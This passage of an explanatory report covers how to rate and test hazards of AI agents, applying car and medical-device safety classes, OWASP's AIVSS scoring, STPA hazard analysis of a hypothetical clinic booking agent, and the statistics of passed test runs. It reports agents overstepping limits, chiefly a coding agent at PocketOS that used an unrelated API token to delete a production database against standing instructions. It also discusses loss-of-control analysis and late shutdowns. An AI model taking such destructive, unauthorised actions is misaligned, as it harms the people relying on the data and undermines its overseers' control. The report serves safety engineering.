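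The second edition will probably replace the classes. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft has two levels of process rigor. Level I essentially replaces class A, and level II covers B and C. Under IEC's draft scope, an assessor would judge conformity by inspecting the documentation and assessing the work required for the level. B and C may not stay merged in practice. The Johner Institute reports that in July 2026 a German committee was discussing guidance that would let manufacturers partly restore the two classes within level II.

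IEC 62304 also requires device makers to write a report on every problem they detect in the software and state how critical it is. Its notes add that a problem may show that the software is in the wrong safety class. A defect can therefore increase the work the manufacturer must do on the whole product. In a typical severity gate, by contrast, a critical finding blocks one version, and once the team has fixed it, the next version goes through the same tests.

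### Rating a rude reply and a deletion

The booking company can apply this reasoning to its own findings, but the result would not be a valid ASIL or software safety class because neither standard covers its agent. The exercise is still useful because the team has to consider more than how bad the worst outcome would be.

In the table below, exposure means how often the agent works while patients depend on the records, and controllability means how likely the clinic's staff are to notice a mistake and correct it in time. Severity is S3 for both deletions because a missed dialysis session can be fatal.

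| Finding | Reasoning borrowed from cars | Reasoning borrowed from medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Rude reply to a receptionist | S0, so no integrity level | No hazardous situation, so class A if the agent could do nothing worse |
| Deletion command sent to the production database; an alarm goes off within minutes, and the agent can't touch the backups | S3, E4, C1: the sum is 8, as for ASIL B | Outside controls may make the risk acceptable: class A |
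| The same command; no alarm, and the agent can delete the backups too | S3, E4, C3: the sum is 10, as for ASIL D | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury: class C |

A severity gate would probably label both deletions "critical". The label does not account for exposure, so it would be the same for a clinic that closed last year and a dialysis unit an hour before it opens. It also does not account for whether the company can restore the data or whether a person would notice in time. For self-driving vehicles, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability ratings will generally rise to C3, because the person inside may be unable to intervene. Similarly, there may be no one watching when the booking agent merges records at night.

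The rude reply could need a severity rating above S0, for example if a patient who receives it then cancels a dialysis session.

Only some safeguards are allowed to lower a rating. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that under ISO 26262, engineers rate a system as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. By the same logic, a prompt instruction to ask before deleting would not count, because it is part of the agent. A separate filter on the database could count as an outside control under IEC 62304. The appointment list that the clinic prints every morning could also count if the staff check it, even though it isn't a functional safety measure.

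The medical standard also gives one class to a whole software system, based on the worst harm it can contribute to. The same language model writes the booking agent's messages and its deletion commands. If the deletions put the agent in class C, the part that writes messages is in class C too, unless the company can separate the two. A gate labels each finding separately, so a harmless finding doesn't get a more serious label because of what else the agent could have done.

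### Severity scores for agents

Security teams often take the words "critical" and "high" from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10, depending on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. Assessors can record how well a system would recover from an attack, but this doesn't change the score.

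The security non-profit OWASP has adapted CVSS for agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on March 19. The assessor scores ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The booking agent would get a 1 for tools, since it has broad powers over a database and cloud services, and a 1 for autonomy if it changes live records without human approval. The sum of the ten, F, raises the CVSS score B:

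uplift = (10 − B) × F/10 × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown a working attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation, and 0.67 for strong mitigation. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. With B = 8.7, F = 8 and T = 0.97, the uplift is about 1.0, and the score without mitigation is 9.7, which is rated critical.

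The mitigation factor, M, can determine whether a gate blocks an agent. All ten of OWASP's worked examples assume no mitigation. Seven are rated critical and three high, so a gate that blocks ratings of high or above would block all ten. With strong mitigation, M is 0.67 and the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is medium, so the same gate would never block anything. OWASP says that 0.67 is provisional and that it will adjust the value as data come in.

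A new version of the formula can also change the decision. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the agent's properties. In one attack it describes, a shopping agent reuses a valid payment authorization. With B = 8.9 and F = 4, the attack scored 6.3, or medium. Version 0.8 gives 9.3, or critical, for the same inputs.

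OWASP warns teams against averaging scores or ranking findings within the same band, because a step from 5 to 6 doesn't mean the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. It also recommends a classification closer to an ASIL, in which a committee classes each agent as high, moderate or low risk before deployment, and the class sets the depth of review and testing. The booking agent could then need extra testing even if the gate had found nothing.

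### Do raters agree?

All these methods depend on human judgment. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate flaws again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% changed a severity rating. In the study, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful. A gate that blocks releases at "high" could therefore stop an agent in March and pass the same agent in December because the same flaw was rated differently.

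The scores in *Beyond the Mandate* were more consistent between raters. After two practice examples, eight people rated the individual properties of 25 of its threats, and the researchers calculated the bands from those ratings. Pairs of raters reached the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98. The test used version 0.5 and assumed no mitigation for any threat, so the raters did not have to judge M.

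The strength of a safeguard may be harder to agree on. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and differed by more than one level on only one control. They disagreed mostly where documents described a control but they could find no artifact to inspect. They settled ambiguous cases by taking the lower score. In AIVSS, raising the mitigation rating one step, from partial to strong, would lower the administrator-credentials example from 8.1 to 6.5, and it would pass the gate.

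Car makers also have trouble rating hazards consistently. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* notes that ISO 26262 has no truly objective rating method and that ratings vary both between experts and for the same expert over time. Like the standard, it recommends choosing the more pessimistic class. Engineers can also compare their ratings with the examples in SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), which are for systems that control a car's motion. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2017) proposes explicit rating rules and reports that they reduced the variation, but warns that incomplete or poorly explained rules still leave room for interpretation.

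*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from real automotive hazard analyses, shows how much checking a careful rating can involve. Certified engineers made the original ratings in workshops, and colleagues reviewed them. For the benchmark, after a calibration phase, two safety engineers independently examined each case. A final check confirmed that each set of severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) classes led to the correct ASIL. This check is easy to automate, but it can't detect an S2 that should have been an S3.

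## How would a hazard analysis of an agent be done?

Hazard analysis means listing the hazards and tracing how each could come about. Reviewers can correct a hazard's wrong rating only if the hazard is on the list. The older methods concentrate on parts that break.

### Failure modes and fault trees

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers write down the ways each part of the system can fail and what would follow. For the clinics' database, they might write that if the main disk stops working, the copy on a second disk takes over.

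A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Engineers start from one unwanted event, such as the loss of the appointment records, and work back through its causes. They join causes with AND if the event needs all of them, and with OR if any one is enough. Suppose the records disappear only if both disks fail, and each disk has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the tree gives a simple estimate of the chance that both fail that year:

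P(both disks fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Both methods suit parts that wear out, because manufacturers have failure data for them and separate parts often fail independently. But if the agent deletes the day's appointments, the database software correctly copies the deletion to the second disk within a second, and the records are lost even though both disks are working. An engineer could add "agent deletes valid appointments" to the tree as another cause, but nobody has a reliable failure rate for it, and the entry wouldn't explain why the agent did it.

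The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which every part met its requirements. The Mars Polar Lander's software was required to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs could set off the same signal, but the software requirements didn't mention this, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

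The handbook's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts identify who or what controls the system, when a command would be dangerous, and why the controller might give it anyway. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods did and many more, at lower cost. They are leading proponents of the method, and the handbook gives no figures for those comparisons.

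### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps. In the first, stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent. For the booking company, the main one is that a patient misses treatment and comes to harm. Others could be a leak of patient data or clinics that cannot open.

The analysts then name the hazards. The handbook defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and it adds that the system must never need to be in that state. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, since flying is what aircraft are for. "The agent can delete appointments" fits the ISO/IEC guide's definition of a hazard but not this one, because the agent needs that power for its work. Two hazards that do qualify are:

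- H1: The calendar lacks an appointment that a patient is due to attend.
- H2: The company cannot restore missing appointments before the patients are due.

Negating a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For H2, the constraint is that the company must be able to restore missing appointments before the patients are due. The method is left open at this stage because choosing a solution early could rule out a better one.

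The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. For the booking agent, it has three controllers:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations engineers | The agent and the backups | Set the prompt and permissions; stop the agent; restore data | Alarms, traces, calls from clinics |
| Clinic staff | The agent's tasks | Request changes to bookings | Confirmation messages, the printed morning list |
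| Agent | The database, servers and storage | Add, change and delete records; create, resize and delete servers and storage | Query results, status and error messages |

Every controller acts on a process model, which is the handbook's term for the controller's representation of the thing it controls. The agent's process model comes from its prompt, the task, the tool results so far and what the language model learned in training. Any of these can be out of date or wrong.

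Drawing the structure can already reveal a flaw. The clinic staff are most likely to notice a missing appointment, but they have no command to stop the agent or restore the data. They have to phone an engineer, who may take a while to reach at six in the morning.

### Six unsafe commands

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways: nobody gives it when the system needs it; somebody gives it when they shouldn't; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The handbook calls each result an unsafe control action. For deleting and restoring appointments, six of them are:

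| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The agent deletes appointments that patients are still due to attend | H1 |
| Wrong order | The agent deletes a duplicate patient record before its appointments have moved to the record it keeps | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The agent lets a bulk clean-up continue after it has started removing valid appointments | H1 |
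| Given wrongly | The agent deletes the storage that holds the production database or its backups | H1, H2 |
| Not given | The engineer on call doesn't order a restore when valid appointments are missing | H1 |
| Wrong timing | The engineer orders the restore after the first affected patient was due | H2 |

Each entry gives the actual circumstances of the agent's action but not the reason for it. "The agent deletes appointments because it takes them for duplicates" would be a mistake at this stage, because the agent could also delete them for other reasons. The analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

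The fourth step gives the reasons as loss scenarios. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a set of workshop slides from MIT and Google, sorts these scenarios into four classes. In the slides' example, a faulty software version stays live because nobody rolls the service back to the previous one. The engineer may receive correct error reports but not act, or the reports may not show the problem. Or the engineer may order a rollback that the system never receives, or receives but does not carry out.

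For the booking agent, the analysts would turn each scenario into a design constraint, a gate test or a monitoring rule. The easiest scenario to test is the deletion of valid appointments. A dialysis patient may have three sessions a week at the same hour, and the agent could read the bookings correctly but treat the repeats as duplicates. The team can put recurring sessions in the sandbox, ask the agent to clean up the bookings and fail the run if it deletes any of them.

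The wrong order is harder to catch. Suppose the agent asks the database to move the appointments, gets the reply "accepted", and then deletes the old record. In a sandbox with a few hundred invented patients, the move finishes at once and the run passes. On a busy Monday, the move may wait in a queue for several minutes, and the agent would delete the record with the appointments still attached. A test could catch this only if somebody thought to reproduce the queue. A design constraint that makes the database refuse to delete any patient record with future appointments is more reliable.

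A bulk clean-up could go on too long if the agent starts it with too broad a search, moves on to another task and gets no reports on its progress. A monitoring rule could pause the job and alert an engineer if it deletes more than, say, 20 future appointments. The gate can test this rule by deliberately starting a job that would exceed the limit.

No scenario suite could cover the other three. Suppose the agent gets a login error while working on a test copy of the database, decides to recreate the copy's storage, and uses a cloud key that also works in production. The constraint is that no key within the agent's reach may delete production storage or backups. The sandbox contains only the keys that the team put there and a stand-in for the cloud interface, so no number of scenarios would reveal a key that someone left on a real machine.

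The engineer may fail to order a restore because the alarm tracks only the total number of appointments. If the agent deletes 200 on a day when the clinics add 210, the total rises and no alarm sounds. A better rule would raise an alarm whenever an upcoming appointment disappears without a cancellation request. Even after an alarm, the engineer may hesitate. Thomas and colleagues suggest that engineers who see errors might leave a faulty version running because no customer has complained, or because they doubt the older version will work. The scenario suite tests the agent but doesn't test how the engineer responds.

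A restore could be late because a rule requires a second engineer to approve it, or because the backup needs a database version the company no longer has. The company can set a time limit and hold regular timed drills in which staff restore a real backup. These drills test the company's staff and backups, so the results don't depend on which version of the agent is being considered for release.

A hazard analysis takes more time than reading a gate's report, though perhaps not much by engineering standards. Thomas and colleagues report that one analysis took 26 engineer hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that was approved and ready to ship. They don't estimate how many flaws the analysis missed or compare it with another review of the same design.

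### The deletion at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder described it on X the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match.

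The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an API token, a key that authorizes commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Then it sent a single delete command. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in.

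The agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had broken this rule and guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but both companies published the command, and neither disputes it.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes and offered no way to limit it. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and this one had the broadest access available, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

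Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (May 1, 2026) announced that the API now has the same 48-hour window.

An STPA done in March would probably have exposed the danger to the backups. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The API documentation also stated clearly that deletion was permanent, as a Railway employee pointed out in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on April 13. An analyst who starts from H2 has to ask where the backups are and what could remove them, and both answers were in the documentation. The resulting constraint, that no single command may remove both the data and every usable backup, protects the company regardless of what the agent does or why. PocketOS got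 its data back because Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, which Crane didn't know about.

The token would have been harder to find because a control structure usually shows the commands each controller is supposed to have. On a diagram of PocketOS, the coding agent would have controlled staging and the token would have appeared, if at all, under domain management, with no line from either to the production volume.

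The fourth step gives the analyst a second chance to find the problem. Thomas and colleagues list a command from another controller as one example of a cause. For the production volume, the analyst would have to ask who else can send a delete command. Any person or program with a sufficiently powerful token can. STPA would prompt the analyst to look for those tokens, but somebody would still have to search the company's machines and check what each token permits, for example by trying it on a throwaway volume. An analyst who assumed, as Crane did, that the token could do only what it was created for would have missed this cause. Asking who else can send a delete command also looks more obvious now than it would have in March.

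Tests were no more likely to find the token. Crane quotes the chief executive's first reaction as "We have evals for this" (evals are test suites for AI behavior). According to Abdelwahab, Railway continuously tests the agent built into its dashboard, but Crane's agent bypassed the dashboard and called the API directly. A scan of declared tools and permissions, like Three Moons Lab's, could also have missed a token that nobody had declared.

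Sometimes the dangerous access is already known. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a production team that had given an agent access to its server, and the agent reportedly wiped the finished season. A control structure would have shown that access from the start.

### Two studies of agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that leaks private information. The agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Each tool worked correctly, but using them together caused the harm.

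The procedure adapts the early steps of STPA. The analysts list everyone the agent affects, what those people value and how they could lose it, and then look for behavior that could cause the loss. As described, the procedure doesn't model a control structure or check for the four ways a command can be unsafe, so it is simpler than the analysis in the STPA handbook.

Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. Some rules limit where data can go. Each piece of data has a label, such as "private", and each tool has a label for what it can do. The software blocks private data from reaching a tool that sends it to people without access. Other rules set the order of actions. For example, the agent must email every attendee directly after each change to an event. If a case is unclear, the software asks the user.

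To test the idea, the researchers described the agent, tools and rules in Alloy, a language for formal models. Alloy's analyzer checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This shows that the rules work in the model for sequences up to that length, provided the labels are correct. The test did not include a language model. They left building the enforcement software for later, as well as measuring how many risky interactions the rules would cover and how often users would tire of confirming things.

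Information-flow limits alone wouldn't stop the booking agent from deleting appointments, because a deletion doesn't send data anywhere. A rule about the order of actions could help, for example by blocking the deletion of a patient record until the database confirms that the appointments have moved.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analyzed a much larger system, a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own code. They examined how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. They applied STPA and two related methods. They decided against FMEA because it looks at parts one by one, and against fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no single event that starts it.

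One of these, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks a written plan for missing controllers and feedback. The researchers assembled the plan from AI companies' published safety frameworks, reports and the law. Four of its control actions, including pausing or restricting the model, had no named person or team to carry them out. The plan named someone who could allow early use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could withdraw that permission. The companies may well have such people without mentioning them in public.

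One problem the researchers found with STPA was that the command to shut down an agent could come too late, because approval takes time or the warning is delayed. According to their sources, human review comes about 30 minutes after an agent's work. The booking agent would do about 20 more tasks in that time, and the agent at PocketOS acted in only nine seconds.

The remaining method is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to find problems that build up through ordinary work when nothing has failed. For example, a company may switch to a new model overnight while its monitoring remains tuned to the old one. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check only whether the two match. Analysts using FRAM normally assume that technology varies little from one use to the next, but the researchers had to drop that assumption for the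 agent.

Carlucci and colleagues say that all three methods produced findings that an analysis of the model alone would have missed. They ran no such analysis, but the claim is plausible because many of the findings concern staff, approvals and monitoring, which tests of a model don't include. They had no operational data, so they didn't establish that any of the hazards occurs in a real company, and they didn't rank them. They leave the ranking to companies with their own incident records.

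### Objections to the method

Carlucci and colleagues accept the objection that two analysts would produce different analyses of the same agent, since analysts must judge where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which scenarios belong together. They defend the method because it records these judgments so that others can check them. In the handbook's version, every unsafe control action refers to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so a reviewer can see, for instance, that the booking company never considered a late restore.

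The defense works less well for anything missing from the diagram. A reviewer who sees only the diagram can't spot a token that was left out, but a second team that starts from the agent's real permissions might. Neither of the 2026 studies had separate teams analyze the same agent, so they don't show how much the results would vary between teams.

Analysts also cannot show that they have found every unsafe case. Leveson and Thomas call the four ways an action can be unsafe "provably complete", but that applies only to the categories, and the analyst still has to think of the circumstances. No proof could show that recurring dialysis sessions were the last case worth considering. A language model can suggest more cases. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to generate loss scenarios and another to group them, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider, and they treat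 the results as candidates.

A good constraint also covers causes that nobody listed. If the database refuses to delete a patient record with future appointments, it doesn't matter whether the agent misread a reply, followed planted instructions or did something nobody has thought of. This is the main advantage of a guard, a mechanism outside the model that limits what the agent can do. The company can tolerate gaps in its list of causes, but it still needs to know every route to the database.

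The hardest objection to answer is that some agents have no fixed list of functions. Engineers who analyze brakes know what the brakes are for, but users can ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because they consider precise safety requirements too difficult to write for general-purpose agents.

A team can partly avoid this problem by analyzing commands instead of tasks. Nobody can list everything that clinics will ask of the booking agent, but the agent can change appointments only through its tools. If those tools offer just "move appointment", "cancel appointment" and "merge records", the analysts have three commands to examine, each in four ways. If the database tool accepts any database statement, or the agent has a command line, as the agent at PocketOS did, there are too many possible commands to list.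 Narrow tools make the analysis manageable, but they also prevent the agent from doing jobs that nobody foresaw, and those jobs may be why the company wanted an agent.

The alternative is to keep the agent general and the analysis broad, as Carlucci and colleagues did when they treated all of the coding agent's work as changes to one codebase. Their finding that a shutdown command may come too late applies to almost any agent, but an engineer at PocketOS would still have had to find the token.

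## How much do passed tests prove about rare failures?

A team can turn many of the hazards it finds into test scenarios, and it will normally ship only a version that passes them. If the booking agent passes all 300 scenarios, it may still delete valid appointments in a small share of its tasks. A short calculation gives the largest share that is reasonably compatible with passing all 300.

### The limit after a clean run

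Assume that the agent fails each task with the same probability p, independently of every other task. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they keep solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

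p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on an agent's failure rate at about 3/n after n independent tests with no failures. For 300 tests that limit is 1%, which at 1,000 tasks a day would mean an average of ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. The agent may well fail much less often, but the tests alone don't show that.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 tests with no failures, and an agent with exactly that rate would still fail about once every ten days. To show less than one failure a year, the team needs about 1.1 million tests with no failures. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 474 tests instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

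The probability that the agent's failure rate is below 1% depends on what the team believed before testing, so the 5% convention doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. If the team considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, Bayes' rule gives almost exactly even odds that the agent will complete its next 300 tasks without a failure.

A clean result is still strong evidence against common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the sizes of eight sets of safety tests for AI models with the number of tests this kind of calculation requires. The sets are large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

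### What gets past a gate

The same formula gives the chance that a gate finds nothing wrong with a faulty agent:

| The agent fails in | Failures in live use | Passes 50 runs | Passes 300 runs | Passes 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tasks | 10 a day | 60.5% | 5% | Almost never |
| 0.1% of tasks | 1 a day | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% of tasks | 1 every ten days | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

Some published gates use far fewer runs. EvalGate, distributed as the package egate, is advertised with a warning that a small prompt edit can introduce made-up answers in 5% of live traffic. Its sample configuration runs the safety check three times with a threshold of 0.95. If each run either passes or fails, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so all three runs must pass. A fault that appears in 5% of runs will get through 86% of the time (0.95³). At 95% confidence, three clean runs rule out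 only failure rates above 63%.

The sample configuration has two scenarios, and even with three runs of each, the gate would miss the fault 74% of the time. It would need 59 runs to catch the fault 95% of the time. A team can raise the number of runs, since the configuration is only a starting template. EvalGate's sample report also gives a perfect score a confidence interval from 1.000 to 1.000 after five runs of each of three scenarios, although fifteen clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%. The tool probably calculates the interval from the spread of the scores, which is zero when every score is the same.

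Retries weaken a gate further. Developers of ordinary software often rerun a failed test in case the failure was a fluke. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing the gate and the team allows three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

or about 94%. For an agent that fails in 1% of tasks, three attempts at the 300 scenarios raise the chance of a clean run from 5% to 14%, and ten attempts raise it to about 40%.

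*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats success in one attempt, success with retries and success in every attempt as different measures. Retries make sense when somebody can check each result and discard the bad ones, as with draft code. The booking agent gets no second attempt at a deletion. A team that suspects a failure was a fluke can plan more runs in advance and count them all. One failure in a planned 600 runs gives an upper limit of about 0.8% on the failure rate, and the team can study the trace of that failure.

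### How much agents vary between identical runs

An agent that fails in 1% of tasks might always fail on one kind of task in a hundred, or it might have a 1% chance of failing on any task. Rerunning a scenario adds no information in the first case, but in the second it is as informative as testing a new scenario. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 include agents close to each pattern.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, in 12 configurations, using three models with downloadable weights. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and it still varied at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested much stronger models five times on each of 100 difficult engineering tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents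 three attempts at data-analysis tasks, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer.

| Source and model | Attempts | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47% | 9% |
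| *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36% | 15% |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| *DMAIC-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 5 (48 tasks) | 3 | 47.9% | 29.2% |
| *DMAIC-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.1 (48 tasks) | 3 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 88% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost perfectly consistent at operating a computer, but it succeeded in every run on fewer than half of the engineering tasks it could solve. Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar contrast between engineering and data analysis. Consistency therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so the booking company would have to measure it on its own scenarios.

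In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the models remained inconsistent from run to run about which tasks they solved. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The newest models did break fewer safety rules.

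A release gate that compares only overall pass rates can miss changes in individual task results. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs over the same 278 tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result between runs. About 24 went from pass to fail, and about as many went from fail to pass.

An agent can get the same test result repeatedly while taking different actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recorded 1,140 runs of six models on office tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the details they gave those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. This variation didn't predict failure, since much of it was harmless, such as "Alice" in one search and "alice" in another. But variation could matter in a deletion command, where the details include which appointments to delete.

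In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the clinic example. They gave an agent the same de-identified patient records and instructions five times and compared its orders for tests and drugs. With Llama 3.1 8B at a typical temperature, the agent ordered something in 43 of 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the differences included a medical code, a recorded value or a dose. The benchmark still gave 22 of the 43 the same verdict, "fail", all five times. The models tested were small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that the rates apply to other models.

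Safety tests with few repeats can miss this variation. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) found that models which looked alike with up to three samples per prompt had clearly different failure rates with 20 to 100. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, one sample matched the majority verdict of 20 samples 92.5% of the time, and three samples did so 95% of the time. But a majority verdict is the wrong standard for rare harm, because it counts a prompt as safe even when three of 20 samples are harmful.

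### When the calculation doesn't hold

The rule of three assumes that each test is independent, and reruns of the same scenario often aren't. A correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. Let k be the number of runs per scenario and ρ the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. Then

effective number of tests = total runs / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

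If the booking company ran 100 scenarios three times each and ρ were 0.6, its 300 runs would count as about 136 independent tests, and the limit would be 2.2% instead of 1%. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) use the same share in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* to separate real differences between tasks from chance. Across their five agents, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between "pass", "partial" and "fail" over five runs.

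In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the choice of tasks caused two to ten times as much uncertainty as the variation between reruns. A team with a fixed budget should therefore usually add scenarios before adding reruns, but keep some reruns to find intermittent faults.

The tests must also resemble real use. The booking company's scenarios come from recent tasks and past incidents, so their mix may differ from next month's work. If a chain of dialysis units joins the service, recurring appointments could go from 1% of the agent's tasks to 20%. The old test result would still be correct for the old mix of tasks, but it might not hold for the new one.

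The system has to stay the same too. Strictly, each new version starts again with no clean tests, so a team that releases every week would need 30,000 new clean tests each time to keep claiming 1 in 10,000. It can carry old results over only if it has some other reason to believe the change doesn't matter. The model's provider can also change the model between releases. *GardenBench* (2026) checks for such drift by giving models the same prompts every day, and a full set of tests costs less than $50.

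Passed tests also prove less when developers tune the agent against the suite. Suppose three of the 300 scenarios fail and a developer rewrites the prompt until all 300 pass. The developer chose this version because it passes these scenarios, so the result no longer supports a 1% limit on the failure rate for other tasks. Another 300 scenarios that the developer hasn't seen could give a fair estimate, but only until someone uses them to fix the agent.

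Finally, the grader must notice the failures. Graders make mistakes, for example because a check looks in the wrong place. If the grader catches only a share s of the violations, the gate sees failures at the rate s × p, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

A grader that catches 80% of violations raises the upper limit on the violation rate after 300 passed tests from 1% to 1.25%, and one that catches half raises it to 2%. The company also has to estimate the share its grader catches, by testing it on known violations. If the grader catches all 20 in such a test, the true share could still be as low as 86%.

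The correction works only if the grader's misses are spread across all kinds of violation. If the grader never detects the deletion of recurring appointments, s is zero for that kind of failure, and no number of tests will reveal it.

### Numerical targets in IEC 61508

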